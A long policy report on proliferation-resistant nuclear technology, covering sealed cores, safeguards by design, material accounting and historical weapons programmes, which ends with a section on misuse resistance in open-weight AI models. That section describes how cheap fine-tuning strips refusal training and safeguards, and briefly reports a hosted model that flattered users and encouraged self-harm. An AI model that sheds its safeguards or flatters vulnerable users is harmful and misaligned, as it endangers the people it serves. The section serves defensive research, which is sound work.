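A sealed core limits access to the fuel, whatever isotopes the fuel contains. The supplier would deliver a reactor with decades of fuel inside and eventually take the core back unopened. The operator would never refuel it, so the site would not need a store of fresh fuel or equipment for handling spent fuel. This would make it harder for the host state to divert fuel secretly or irradiate undeclared uranium, and would give thieves fewer opportunities.

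The best-known example is Toshiba's 4S, a small sodium-cooled reactor for remote places such as Galena, Alaska, that would run for about 30 years on one load of HALEU. Bathke (2021), in *Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, calculated that the core would contain 453 kg of plutonium at the end of that period, about 57 significant quantities, or roughly one for every six months of operation. He labels it "SG-Pu", apparently meaning "super-grade", which is purer than weapons-grade plutonium. The sealed core would therefore contain better weapons material than ordinary spent fuel does.

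The barrier is weakest in a breakout. A state that seized the reactor late in its life would have plutonium built up over decades, along with the unused HALEU. It would still have to open the core and reprocess the fuel, but the seal would do little to delay it. A seal helps mainly by making tampering obvious, so its value depends on other governments noticing and responding. The supplier's government also has to accept the used core, and the United States found taking back foreign fuel politically difficult when it planned the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership.

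Bathke looked at six small reactor designs and concluded that all of them needed the same safeguards and security as a full-sized plant. Even Argentina's CAREM, which produced the least plutonium of the three conventional water-cooled designs, produced 19 kg per fuel cycle. He cautioned that he needed more information from the designers to assess the risks fully.

### What anyone has built

High burnup is the only one of these measures in wide use. Utilities adopted it mainly for economic reasons, and the lower-quality plutonium is a side effect. Average burnup in American pressurised-water reactors has risen from about 25 megawatt-days per kilogram of fuel to between 45 and 50. Denatured plutonium does not appear to have progressed beyond tests like Saito's.

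China has the most advanced thorium project, a small experimental molten-salt reactor called TMSR-LF1. TRTR (2025), an American association of research reactor operators, noted that the reactor had reportedly first converted thorium into uranium in November 2025. China is pursuing the programme mainly because it has thorium reserves and wants reactors that need little cooling water. Because China already has nuclear weapons, the design's resistance to state proliferation would matter mainly if China exported the design.

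India has proposed two versions of its thorium reactor. The domestic version's fresh fuel would contain 123 kg of plutonium and 164 kg of uranium-233 per cycle. The export version would use only thorium and low-enriched uranium. It would still produce 13 kg of plutonium per cycle, compared with the 40 kg left in the domestic version's spent fuel. The export version's fuel suggests that proliferation concerns influenced its design. India has not built either version.

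No sealed-core power reactor has entered commercial service. Toshiba discussed the 4S with American regulators but never applied for a licence. In Sweden, a prototype test facility is under construction for SEALER-55, a lead-cooled reactor meant to run for decades without refuelling. According to TRTR, a demonstration reactor could follow as early as 2029. Long-life cores also have commercial appeal because a remote site would not need regular fuel deliveries or a refuelling crew.

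The National Nuclear Laboratory (2019), a research organisation owned by the British government, wrote that the designers of current reactors and fuel cycles had not aimed to make them inherently resistant to proliferation or theft. It noted that international programmes for new reactors had identified a need to strengthen this resistance.

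## Designing nuclear plants so that inspectors can verify them

Altered fuels and sealed cores still need inspection, so designers can also make a plant easier to inspect. "Safeguards by design" means planning for IAEA inspections early, when changes to the design are still cheap. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) gives the IAEA's account of the practice. A designer might provide a bracket for a camera, a hole in a wall for its cable, or a place on a container to attach a seal.

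These features should help inspectors notice sooner if someone removes nuclear material such as plutonium, but they do not make the material less useful for weapons. The IAEA still counts safeguards as part of proliferation resistance, alongside technical design, operating practices and institutional arrangements, according to the definition Therios quotes in *Special Issue on Safeguards*.

The two approaches can overlap, because a simpler plant layout can make diversion both harder to carry out and easier to detect. They can also conflict. Pyroprocessing, for example, yields a product that is less attractive for weapons but harder to measure.

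### What inspectors need from a plant

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies and sealed casks, check their identification numbers and confirm that they are intact. Liquids and powders are harder to verify because every measurement and sample adds some error.

Spent fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant as countable assemblies and becomes bulk material when it is dissolved. Until then, its plutonium content is mainly estimated from reactor calculations. The plutonium is first measured accurately in the input accountability tank, which holds the dissolved fuel. Designers therefore have to give inspectors access to measurements at this tank and at the other points where material enters, leaves or collects.

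Cameras and seals save inspectors from repeating those measurements. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, 12 cameras watch the spent fuel ponds from above, and six underwater cameras show whether shipping casks leave empty (Ehinger and Johnson, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, 2009). Radiation detectors in the unloading canals show which way the fuel is moving. If the record has no gaps, inspectors keep what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge.

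Many of these instruments run unattended, and some can send data directly to the IAEA's offices. The agency needs to know that nobody has altered the data, so designers have to provide tamper-evident housings and encryption. These protections are particularly important when the agency shares the instruments with the operator or the host government.

Inspectors also need drawings of the plant, because plutonium could bypass every instrument through an undeclared pipe. Rokkasho has hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 of them relevant to safeguards. For the most important ones, inspectors watched three complete calibration runs. They also used a laser scanner to record pipework before the operator closed the shielded cells. But they could not check every feature, and the scanner still needed changes before they could take it back into contaminated areas.

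Canada's CANDU reactors are an early example of design for verification. They refuel while running, and inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the storage pool. From the late 1970s, Canadian engineers developed monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters that record each fuel bundle. Whitlock reports that these instruments became part of the standard design.

### The limits of accounting

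For each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even when no nuclear material is missing, measurement error leaves a difference between the amount in a plant's records and the amount measured, so inspectors have to decide whether the difference is too large for error to explain.

*Engineering specificity* (Bourgeois, 2000) reports that a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of fuel a year, such as France's UP3, handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium. An overall measurement uncertainty of 1% would amount to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. Rokkasho has the same fuel capacity, but Sekiguchi (2014) gives its output as 4 tonnes of plutonium, perhaps counting only the fissile isotopes. Even with that lower figure, a 1% uncertainty would be 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

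The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, a loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg, for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

Calculating the balance more often helps detect a sudden theft or diversion. In one month the plant would handle about 670 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. By the same test, inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, even without counting the error in measuring what remains inside the plant.

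A slow diversion is much harder to detect. A state that took 8 kg over a year would remove about 0.7 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly uncertainty. Adding up the months reduces random errors relative to the total, but the error from a constant instrument bias grows in proportion to the throughput.

The IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. Durst and colleagues wrote that accounting alone could not achieve this in a large reprocessing plant. More than 50 experts from five countries and two international organisations had reached the same conclusion in the LASCAR forum, which met from 1988 to 1992 to plan safeguards for such plants.

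### Making up for the measurement error

LASCAR recommended near-real-time accounting, in which the operator frequently estimates the stock inside the plant without shutting it down. At Rokkasho, inspectors are to verify this stock about every ten days. However, the sampling system cannot sample many tanks at once, and some plutonium is always in pipes, pumps and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. The operator built scale models of an extraction column and an evaporator to work out how much the real equipment holds.

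The main additional safeguard at Rokkasho is process monitoring. Instruments track the volume and density of the solutions in the tanks, and inspectors check whether these match the operator's declared operations. Inspectors would need to investigate an unexplained fall in one tank's volume without a matching rise in the next. They also track neptunium through the plant, since an unexpected flow could mean that the operator had changed the process.

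These checks make secret diversion harder because the state would have to falsify several records consistently. But a camera can show that a container has moved without showing how much plutonium it contains. The tank instruments do not measure plutonium concentration, so inspectors still depend on samples. Combining this evidence into a reliable probability of detection is also difficult.

Critics have concluded that such plants should not operate. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) claimed that someone could divert tens of kilograms of plutonium a year from Rokkasho undetected. This is plausible if inspectors rely on accounting alone, but less certain for the whole safeguards system. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues for forbidding commercial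 plutonium plants unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance of detecting significant diversions. LASCAR's experts also accepted that accounting was weak, but thought additional monitoring could make up for it. Neither side can easily test that judgement without a real diversion.

### Retrofit at Tokai, late design at Rokkasho

Adding safeguards after a plant is built can be difficult, as it was at Tokai, which began operating in the late 1970s. At one time the IAEA required design information only six months before a plant started operating, when the operator had already built it. Ehinger and Johnson describe the first attempts to retrofit safeguards at Tokai as unusable or inadequate.

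In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that listed 28 needs and lasted about ten years. Engineers found it nearly impossible to add data lines, and the IAEA gave up on an unattended sampling system because installing one would be too intrusive and expensive. While the plant was running, inspectors had to cover all three shifts.

The IAEA and Japan started discussing safeguards for the Rokkasho plant in 1988, about five years before construction. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* notes that they had no model to follow for a plant of this size. The IAEA received preliminary designs early but could not yet say exactly what it needed, and the operator's contracts made the designs hard to change.

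Several expensive corrections followed, as Ehinger and Johnson report:

- The input accountability tank measured liquid levels by bubbling air through tubes. Sheaths around the tubes trapped the air and distorted the readings, so the operator had to cut them away, even though it had first built a full copy of the tank to study how it would work.
- Most of the inspection instruments had few protections against tampering, and adding these later increased their cost significantly.
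- Work on the inspectors' central data system started so late that the operator had to change how it formatted and sent its declarations.

Rokkasho ended up with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. These reduced the need for inspectors on site, but inspectors spent a lot of time reviewing the images and maintaining the equipment. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, thought a more inventive automated system could have replaced the cameras in some places.

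Japan helps pay for this effort. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a safeguards laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff and an annual budget of $30 million for the center's work across Japan, including safeguards inspections and sample analysis.

Durst and colleagues estimate that the Rokkasho plant itself cost about $20 billion. Without a separate figure for safeguards, nobody can calculate how much money earlier planning would have saved. Because of the plant's many delays, its safeguards do not appear to have had a long test at full commercial output.

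### A fuel factory in Japan and a repository in Finland

The clearest measured benefit comes from a smaller Japanese plant, which opened in 1987 to make MOX fuel for the Monju and Joyo reactors. Much of its production was automated, so inspectors could not easily reach the plutonium. The operator and the IAEA therefore developed the inspection system together from the start of the project.

Padoani and Glinatsis report in *Stato di sviluppo delle principali metodologie per valutare la resistenza alla proliferazione* that after the plant adopted a new inspection approach in August 2008, the staff time spent supporting inspections fell from 22 days a year to between 8 and 10. The plant could also keep running during random inspections, which helped raise its production capacity by 10 to 15% over the next two years.

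These gains are relative to the plant's earlier inspections, which engineers had also planned from the start. They show that later improvements can benefit a plant designed for inspection, but not how much designing for inspection saves compared with retrofitting.

The IAEA had more trouble in Finland, where it could not get official design information early enough for the Olkiluoto 3 reactor and the nearby spent fuel repository. Construction began before the licence was issued, and engineers kept changing the drawings as they built. One result was that instruments and their cables were difficult to install. Finnish licensing law at the time did not address non-proliferation.

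Finland planned to involve the IAEA, the national authorities, the operator and the designers as soon as it decided to build the plant that would seal spent fuel into canisters. Padoani and Glinatsis do not give the cost of the earlier problems or the savings from this change.

Early planning is especially valuable at a repository, because checking a canister again after burial would mean digging it up. Inspectors need to verify the fuel before the operator seals it in and then track every canister underground. Heinonen (2012), in *Spent Fuel Monitoring*, points out that monitoring can last more than 100 years. He recommends simple, robust instruments that inspectors can read remotely, and as little remeasurement as possible.

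### Small, pebble-bed and molten-salt reactors

A small modular reactor that uses ordinary fuel assemblies is not much harder to verify than a large one, but inspectors would have more sites to cover, some of them remote. Rokkasho's remote location made the IAEA rely more heavily on unattended equipment, and small reactors far from cities would have the same problem. If a reactor's core were sealed, inspectors could not look inside it between deliveries.

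Pebble-bed reactors use thousands of fuel balls, each roughly the size of a tennis ball, which move through the core while the reactor runs. Inspectors would find it difficult to identify each ball individually. A single ball contains very little plutonium, so a state would have to divert a great many to collect a significant quantity. Designers could adapt the CANDU approach by putting counters and radiation detectors where balls enter and leave the core. They would also need to account for broken balls and any that leave the normal route.

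A molten-salt reactor with liquid fuel has no fuel assemblies for inspectors to count. The salt's composition changes as the reactor runs, and intense radiation makes sampling difficult. If the plant also processes the salt on site, its accounting problem resembles that of a reprocessing plant. Whitlock gives a hypothetical example in which the designer, the national authorities and the IAEA agree on unattended monitoring and secure sharing of operating data before anyone builds a prototype. The approach is sensible, but the example cannot show that the measurements would be accurate enough.

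Canada tried an early assessment on the ACR-1000, an updated CANDU design. The analysts identified 27 ways to divert material and judged only two potentially very attractive. The IAEA and national authorities could then concentrate on safeguards for the weak points. But the work also showed that many designers considered non-proliferation someone else's job and that established designs were hard to change.

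### Guidance without a requirement

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, but safeguards by design is voluntary. Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues explain in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* that these states must give the IAEA design information as soon as they authorise a nuclear project. Designers and vendors have no such legal duty. A company can therefore settle most of a reactor's design before it has a customer whose government must report the design.

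The IAEA has tried to close this gap with guidance. It introduced the basic principles in *International Safeguards in Nuclear Facility Design and Construction* (2013) and published a volume on reactors in 2014. By 2019 it had added volumes on fuel fabrication, uranium conversion, spent fuel, reprocessing and enrichment, for a total of seven. A further volume covers radioactive waste.

There is much less evidence that the approach is being used. South Korea has applied it to its experimental pyroprocessing facilities, and SHINE Technologies has promised to study it for its American recycling plant. These are individual projects, and there seems to be no public count of how many new reactor designers had consulted the IAEA by 2026.

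Padoani and Glinatsis reported that, according to studies of the practice, companies were unlikely to adopt it universally without a formal requirement or a clear advantage to themselves. A designer in a nuclear-weapon state has the least to gain, because its first customer may not face full IAEA inspection. If the company later exports the reactor, it may have to make changes that it could have made cheaply at the start. National regulators could avoid this by asking for a safeguards plan before licensing a design.

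### Detection and deterrence

Some critics object that verification detects proliferation but does not prevent it, because even perfect monitoring cannot stop a government from taking plutonium out of its own plant. The usual answer is that the threat of detection deters diversion, as Markin argues for material accounting. A government caught within weeks might face sanctions or an attack before it has a weapon.

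Iraq's 1990 plan to divert nuclear material supports part of this argument. Because of the risk of detection, Iraq's leaders scheduled the diversion for just after a routine inspection, but they did not give up the plan. Continuous monitoring would have left them less time to act unnoticed.

Detection also has to come early enough for other governments to act. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state would need at most three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components, so detecting a diversion after a month might be too late. Monitoring does even less to deter a breakout, which a state carries out openly.

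## How much design measures reduced the risk of proliferation

Design measures probably had little influence on which countries built nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted weapons mostly used plants without design barriers, and several built those plants specifically for their weapons programs. The measures did more to keep weapons-usable material away from thieves, although nobody knows how many thefts they prevented.

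### Why there is no direct measurement

Measuring how much design measures reduced the risk would require a comparison with a world where research reactors kept their highly enriched uranium and nobody tried to make nuclear fuel harder to misuse. Comparing countries is a poor substitute, because those that accepted more resistant technology were often the least interested in weapons. The effect of design is also hard to separate from the effects of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and of the tighter export rules that supplier countries adopted soon afterwards, because work on resistant designs was beginning at about the same time. In addition, governments and thieves who give up because of a barrier tend to leave no record.

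In August 2011 the National Academies held a workshop for the Department of Energy on assessing the proliferation risk of fuel cycles. In the published summary, the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), William Charlton of Texas A&M University defines this risk as a sum over every route to a weapon:

Risk = sum of (L × P × C)

L is the likelihood that someone attempts the route in a given period, P is the chance that they succeed without anyone detecting them in time, and C is the consequence if they succeed. A design measure mainly lowers P on one route. L and C are very hard to estimate, and lowering P on one route may raise L on another if a state switches routes.

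States seem to have switched from plutonium to enrichment. Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell University, told the workshop that six of the seven attempts to get weapons before 1970 relied mainly on plutonium, while seven of the nine after 1970 relied on enrichment. He suggested that this was because reprocessing plants and heavy water had become harder to buy and centrifuges had made enrichment easier to hide. Neither reason involves a design barrier. The number of successful attempts also fell, from six to three, but treaties, export controls and diplomatic pressure could explain that just as well as technology.

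### Where the weapons material came from

India came closest to the misuse that designers of proliferation-resistant technology feared. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Mumbai, and separated it in its own PUREX plant. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use CIRUS peacefully, and it called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The IAEA did not inspect the reactor.

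India's CIRUS reactor had no design barrier to proliferation. It ran on natural uranium, so a ban on highly enriched uranium fuel would have made no difference. The National Academies estimate that a reactor of this kind and size makes about one significant quantity of plutonium a year. A reactor running on imported low-enriched uranium would have made less plutonium and left India dependent on a foreign supplier.

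Pakistan made HEU at Kahuta, a dedicated plant outside IAEA inspection. The plant's link to civilian nuclear power was its centrifuge designs, which A. Q. Khan had obtained while working for URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. William Tobey, a former American non-proliferation official, told the 2011 workshop that the greatest proliferation disaster began in a multinational plant, although people often assume such plants are inherently proliferation-resistant.

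Barriers in the fuel could not have stopped Khan from copying drawings. Supplier countries later agreed that any enrichment technology they export must operate as a "black box", which the buyer can run without learning how it works. This rule directly addresses the kind of copying Khan did, but it came too late to contain his designs. Libya, Iran and North Korea had all received some of the information he sold, according to the National Research Council's summary.

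South Africa built its own enrichment plant and used it to make HEU for weapons. Miller (2017) reports in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that South Africa justified the plant by pointing to its nuclear energy programme, so the plant was civilian only in name. South Africa had designed the process itself and was not under inspection, so nobody else could add a barrier to weapons use.

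North Korea produced its plutonium in a graphite reactor at Yongbyon. It built the reactor in secret and did not tell the IAEA about it until 1992, seven years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed no connection to power lines, so the reactor was almost certainly a dedicated military plant.

In 1994 the United States tried to replace North Korea's graphite reactors with a more proliferation-resistant type. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor, which would have needed imported fuel and are less convenient for making weapons-grade plutonium. An international consortium started construction in 2002 but stopped the next year, and the reactors never ran. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restarted its old reactor and tested a weapon in 2006. The freeze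 had delayed its plutonium production by about eight years, but it was an institutional barrier rather than a design measure.

### Iran's enrichment to 20% and 60%

In Iran, a design measure unintentionally gave the government a reason to enrich uranium to a higher level. The United States supplied the Tehran research reactor and its HEU fuel in 1967, and Argentina helped convert the reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20% in the early 1990s. By 2009 that fuel was running out, and talks on a replacement from abroad failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching its own uranium to nearly 20%, saying it needed fuel for the reactor. It did so in declared civilian plants under IAEA inspection.

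Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% in 2014 under an interim deal and resumed in January 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement. That April it began enriching to 60%. It said it needed the material for medical isotopes, but this was a weak explanation because the major producers were giving up targets made of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran is not known to have built a weapon.

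The 20% limit gave Iran a civilian reason to do most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. By a standard calculation, uranium at 20% has already received about nine-tenths of the separation effort needed to reach 90%. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated how long each step would take in a plant with 2,095 advanced Iranian centrifuges. His figures appear in the National Research Council's summary:

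| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From 4% (power reactor fuel) to 20% | 2 months |
| From 20% to 60% | 0.9 months |
| From 60% to 90% | 0.4 months |
| Conversion into metal components | 1 month |

Converting reactors to lower-enriched fuel still did some good. If the Tehran reactor had kept its original fuel, Iran could have claimed a civilian need for uranium enriched to more than 90%. A country without centrifuges could not have used a reactor's need for fuel as an excuse to enrich uranium.

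Under the 2015 agreement, Iran also agreed to redesign and rebuild its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, whose original design was similar to CIRUS, so that it would use low-enriched fuel and make much less plutonium. Iran disabled the original core but never brought the new version into operation, so the value of the redesign remains untested.

### What would have happened without the measures

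Design measures made very little difference in these five countries. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did not face any. Iraq's crash plan of 1990 is the clearest case where a design measure would have mattered, but that measure was not in place.

Richard Stratford of the State Department told the 2011 workshop that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever used plutonium from a commercial light-water reactor in an explosive. This could be because such reactors resist misuse or because states had easier routes to a weapon. The historical record supports both explanations equally well.

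Sweden offers better evidence that the choice of reactor can hinder a weapons programme. According to Miller, Sweden planned in the late 1940s to build heavy-water power reactors that would also produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors were more economical, partly because the United States kept enriched uranium cheap to encourage that choice. These reactors produced lower-quality plutonium, needed American fuel and came with American inspections.

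Sweden gave up the weapons option in the 1960s, partly because its growing dependence on American technology gave the United States leverage. The supply contract was probably a greater barrier than the properties of the plutonium. A state with its own enrichment plant would have been much freer to ignore such a contract.

### Statistical studies of civilian technology and weapons

Political scientists have tested whether civilian nuclear technology leads to weapons. If it does not, making it more resistant to misuse can prevent only a little proliferation.

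*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that civilian nuclear cooperation makes the countries that receive it more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. The data cover more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, to share nuclear technology, material or knowledge for peaceful purposes. The result held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

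Miller's review lists other studies that link proliferation to transfers of sensitive technology, to IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle, and to a country's own supply of uranium, scientists and engineers. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann's article from four other scholars, along with his answer.

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries with power reactors are more likely to start a weapons programme. He examined each country in each year from 1954 to 2000:

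| Situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

Miller ran nine regression models to test whether nuclear energy programmes affect the risk of proliferation. None showed a significant effect at the usual 95% level, and seven of the nine estimated a lower risk. Most controlled for wealth and industry, because industrialised countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs, and some also controlled for alliances, rivalries and type of government. Without such controls, countries with energy programmes appear more likely to proliferate when reactors under construction are counted, but the difference is only borderline significant.

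Miller ran several models that controlled for wealth and industry. In the one least favourable to his argument, an energy programme raised the odds of a weapons programme by 40%, while basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. He repeated the analysis with two other researchers' lists of weapons programmes and again found no significant effect of energy programmes after accounting for the economy.

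The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of events. Miller's percentages imply that only about 15 weapons programmes started in nearly half a century, and removing Iran alone turned one nearly significant result into a clearly insignificant one. With so few cases, a study could easily miss a moderate effect, so Miller's results are evidence against a large effect of energy programmes but do not rule out a smaller one. Fuhrmann also had few cases to work with. Scholars have reported more than thirty statistically significant causes of proliferation, more than so few events can reliably support.

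### Why the two findings can both be right

Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Miller counted reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that Miller lists as having pursued weapons without an energy programme. A country like Iraq can therefore strengthen the link between cooperation and weapons in Fuhrmann's study and weaken the link between energy and weapons in Miller's.

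Some governments may also have sought foreign training and research reactors because they already wanted weapons. Five of the ten countries that had energy programmes while pursuing weapons began the weapons work first. Tobey likewise said at the 2011 workshop that weapons programmes often lead to energy programmes that serve as cover.

Miller argues that nuclear energy programmes restrain governments from building weapons as well as helping them do it. The programmes attract spies and inspectors, and they depend on imports that other countries can cut off. He tested the idea with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme, and 52% when it did not. They were also much more likely to overestimate the weapons programme when the country had an energy programme,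 so they were no more accurate overall.

American sanctions followed a similar pattern. The United States sanctioned countries pursuing weapons in 29% of years if they had an energy programme, and in 9% if they did not. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands because the United States controlled the fuel for reactors that would soon supply half the island's electricity.

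The restraint has limits, since by Miller's count four of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight without one (38%). That difference is far too small to mean much. Miller counts North Korea among the countries without an energy programme, and moving it to the other group would widen the gap to 50% against about 29%.

Neither study compared more resistant designs with less resistant ones, but their results suggest some limits to what design can do. Fuhrmann's findings imply that it is training and know-how that help a weapons programme, in which case making fuel less attractive for weapons would not address the problem. If dependence on imports restrains governments, a reactor that needs foreign fuel may do more to prevent proliferation than one whose plutonium has isotopes poorly suited to weapons.

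### What resistance scores offer policymakers

Participants in the 2011 workshop did not reach a consensus on whether scores for proliferation resistance helped officials make decisions. Officials wanted to know which countries were likely to seek weapons, which technologies they could safely share and where trouble might appear, but the scores mostly measured how hard a plant would be to misuse.

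Charlton said that none of the methods could predict proliferation and that all involved subjective judgement, which a numerical result can hide. Robert Bari, who had led the 2009 comparison of reprocessing methods, thought it was difficult to reduce a plant's resistance to one number because too much depended on the route and on what the analyst assumed about the adversary. Others still wanted a single figure because it would be easy to explain to a minister or a member of Congress. Some feared that politicians or foreign governments would quote it without its assumptions.

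Checking a score against history is also difficult. According to the National Research Council's summary, proliferation is rare, the records are incomplete and the few people with first-hand knowledge are retiring. The existing models were so alike that they would probably produce similar results, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the results were correct.

The officials at the workshop had found that advanced reprocessing methods differed too little from one another to change American policy on where plants should be or how well they should be guarded. John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, doubted that an analysis of proliferation resistance would affect a country's decision to build a reactor. He thought an offer to take back a country's spent fuel could persuade it not to build its own reprocessing or enrichment plant.

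Scoring has more modest uses. Bari considered the structured search for weak points valuable even without a final score. Comparing two versions of the same plant also requires fewer guesses about politics than estimating the risk of either one.

### Whether claims of resistance make exports easier

Some critics argue that calling a technology proliferation-resistant can increase the risk of proliferation by making the technology harder to refuse, as with South Korea's argument for pyroprocessing. Dunbar Lockwood, an American safeguards official, told the workshop that people too often took "proliferation resistant" to mean "proliferation-proof". Warren Miller, a former head of the Department of Energy's nuclear office, added that other countries may copy whatever technology the United States adopts, and that the companies that build it will want to export it.

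Fuhrmann's results strengthen this argument. If even training scientists raises the risk, an impure product is unlikely to make it safe to export a complete reprocessing plant. The buyer learns to handle radioactive material remotely and run the chemistry, and would still have those skills if it later decided to make pure plutonium.

In partial reply, Pilat argues that resistant designs can bring benefits when governments combine them with effective inspections and other non-proliferation measures, so a sensible exporter would treat the design as an addition to those conditions. Stratford also warned that if the United States refused to deal with a country, another supplier would step in, perhaps on weaker terms.

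The reply is convincing for ordinary power reactors, which leave the buyer dependent on imported fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted a legally binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, so a supplier can sometimes sell reactors and still withhold the most sensitive plants. The reply is much weaker for reprocessing and enrichment plants, because a country that owns them depends less on its suppliers, which then have less leverage over it.

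### Evidence for each measure against each threat

In the table, "effect" means that experience, calculation or expert analysis indicates that the measure makes the route harder, not that anyone has counted fewer attempts. "Little or none" means the evidence suggests the measure gives no useful protection, and "missing" means there is too little evidence to judge.

The evidence is strongest for theft. Tobey reported that in seventeen of eighteen cases where nuclear material had escaped a state's control, the material was in bulk form, such as powder, rather than in countable items such as fuel assemblies. This suggests that large, countable items are harder to steal, although thieves may also have had more opportunities to take powder.

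| Measure | Theft | Diversion | Misuse | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing and removing HEU | Effect: no HEU left to steal once a site is clear | Effect if the state cannot enrich uranium; little otherwise | Little or none: LEU fuel makes more plutonium | Effect if the state cannot enrich uranium; little otherwise |
| Radiation from spent fuel | Effect, but it fades over decades | Little or none | Missing | Little or none: a few months' delay at most |
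| Reprocessing without pure plutonium | Small effect | Little or none; some methods are harder to inspect | Little or none: the state can change the process | Little or none: days to weeks of delay |
| Diluting uranium-233 with uranium-238 | Effect | Effect if the state cannot enrich uranium; little otherwise | Missing | Effect if the state cannot enrich uranium; little otherwise |
| Plutonium with more of the heavier isotopes or plutonium-238 | Little or none at achievable levels | Small effect on states that need reliable weapons | Little or none: the state can remove fuel early | Small effect on states that need reliable weapons |
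| Sealed long-life cores | Missing: no power reactor in service | Missing | Missing | Little or none, by calculation |
| Safeguards by design | Missing | Effect on inspection effort; missing for detection of real diversions | Missing | Little or none: the state acts openly |

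## Building misuse resistance into open-weight AI models

AI developers face a similar design problem with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A model that helps biologists and programmers may also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into computers. Researchers have tried to build misuse resistance into the parameters by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing dangerous knowledge after training, and training models to withstand tampering. In tests, filtering the data has held up longest against tampering, but it suits only some kinds of knowledge, and no method has withstood every attack.

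### Why refusal training is weak once the weights are public

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model can predict the text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests.

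Refusal training changes a model's answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. The developer of a hosted model, which users reach only through a company's servers, can also add filters and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove the filters and undo the refusal training by fine-tuning.

Undoing a model's safety training is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several demonstrations. One team did it to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own business may weaken them by accident.

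*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers also cannot undo an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

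Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering require a lot of fine-tuning. Researchers usually measure the amount in steps or tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text, and a token is a word or part of a word.

### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch instead of restoring what is already there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of the same design from scratch, some of them on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

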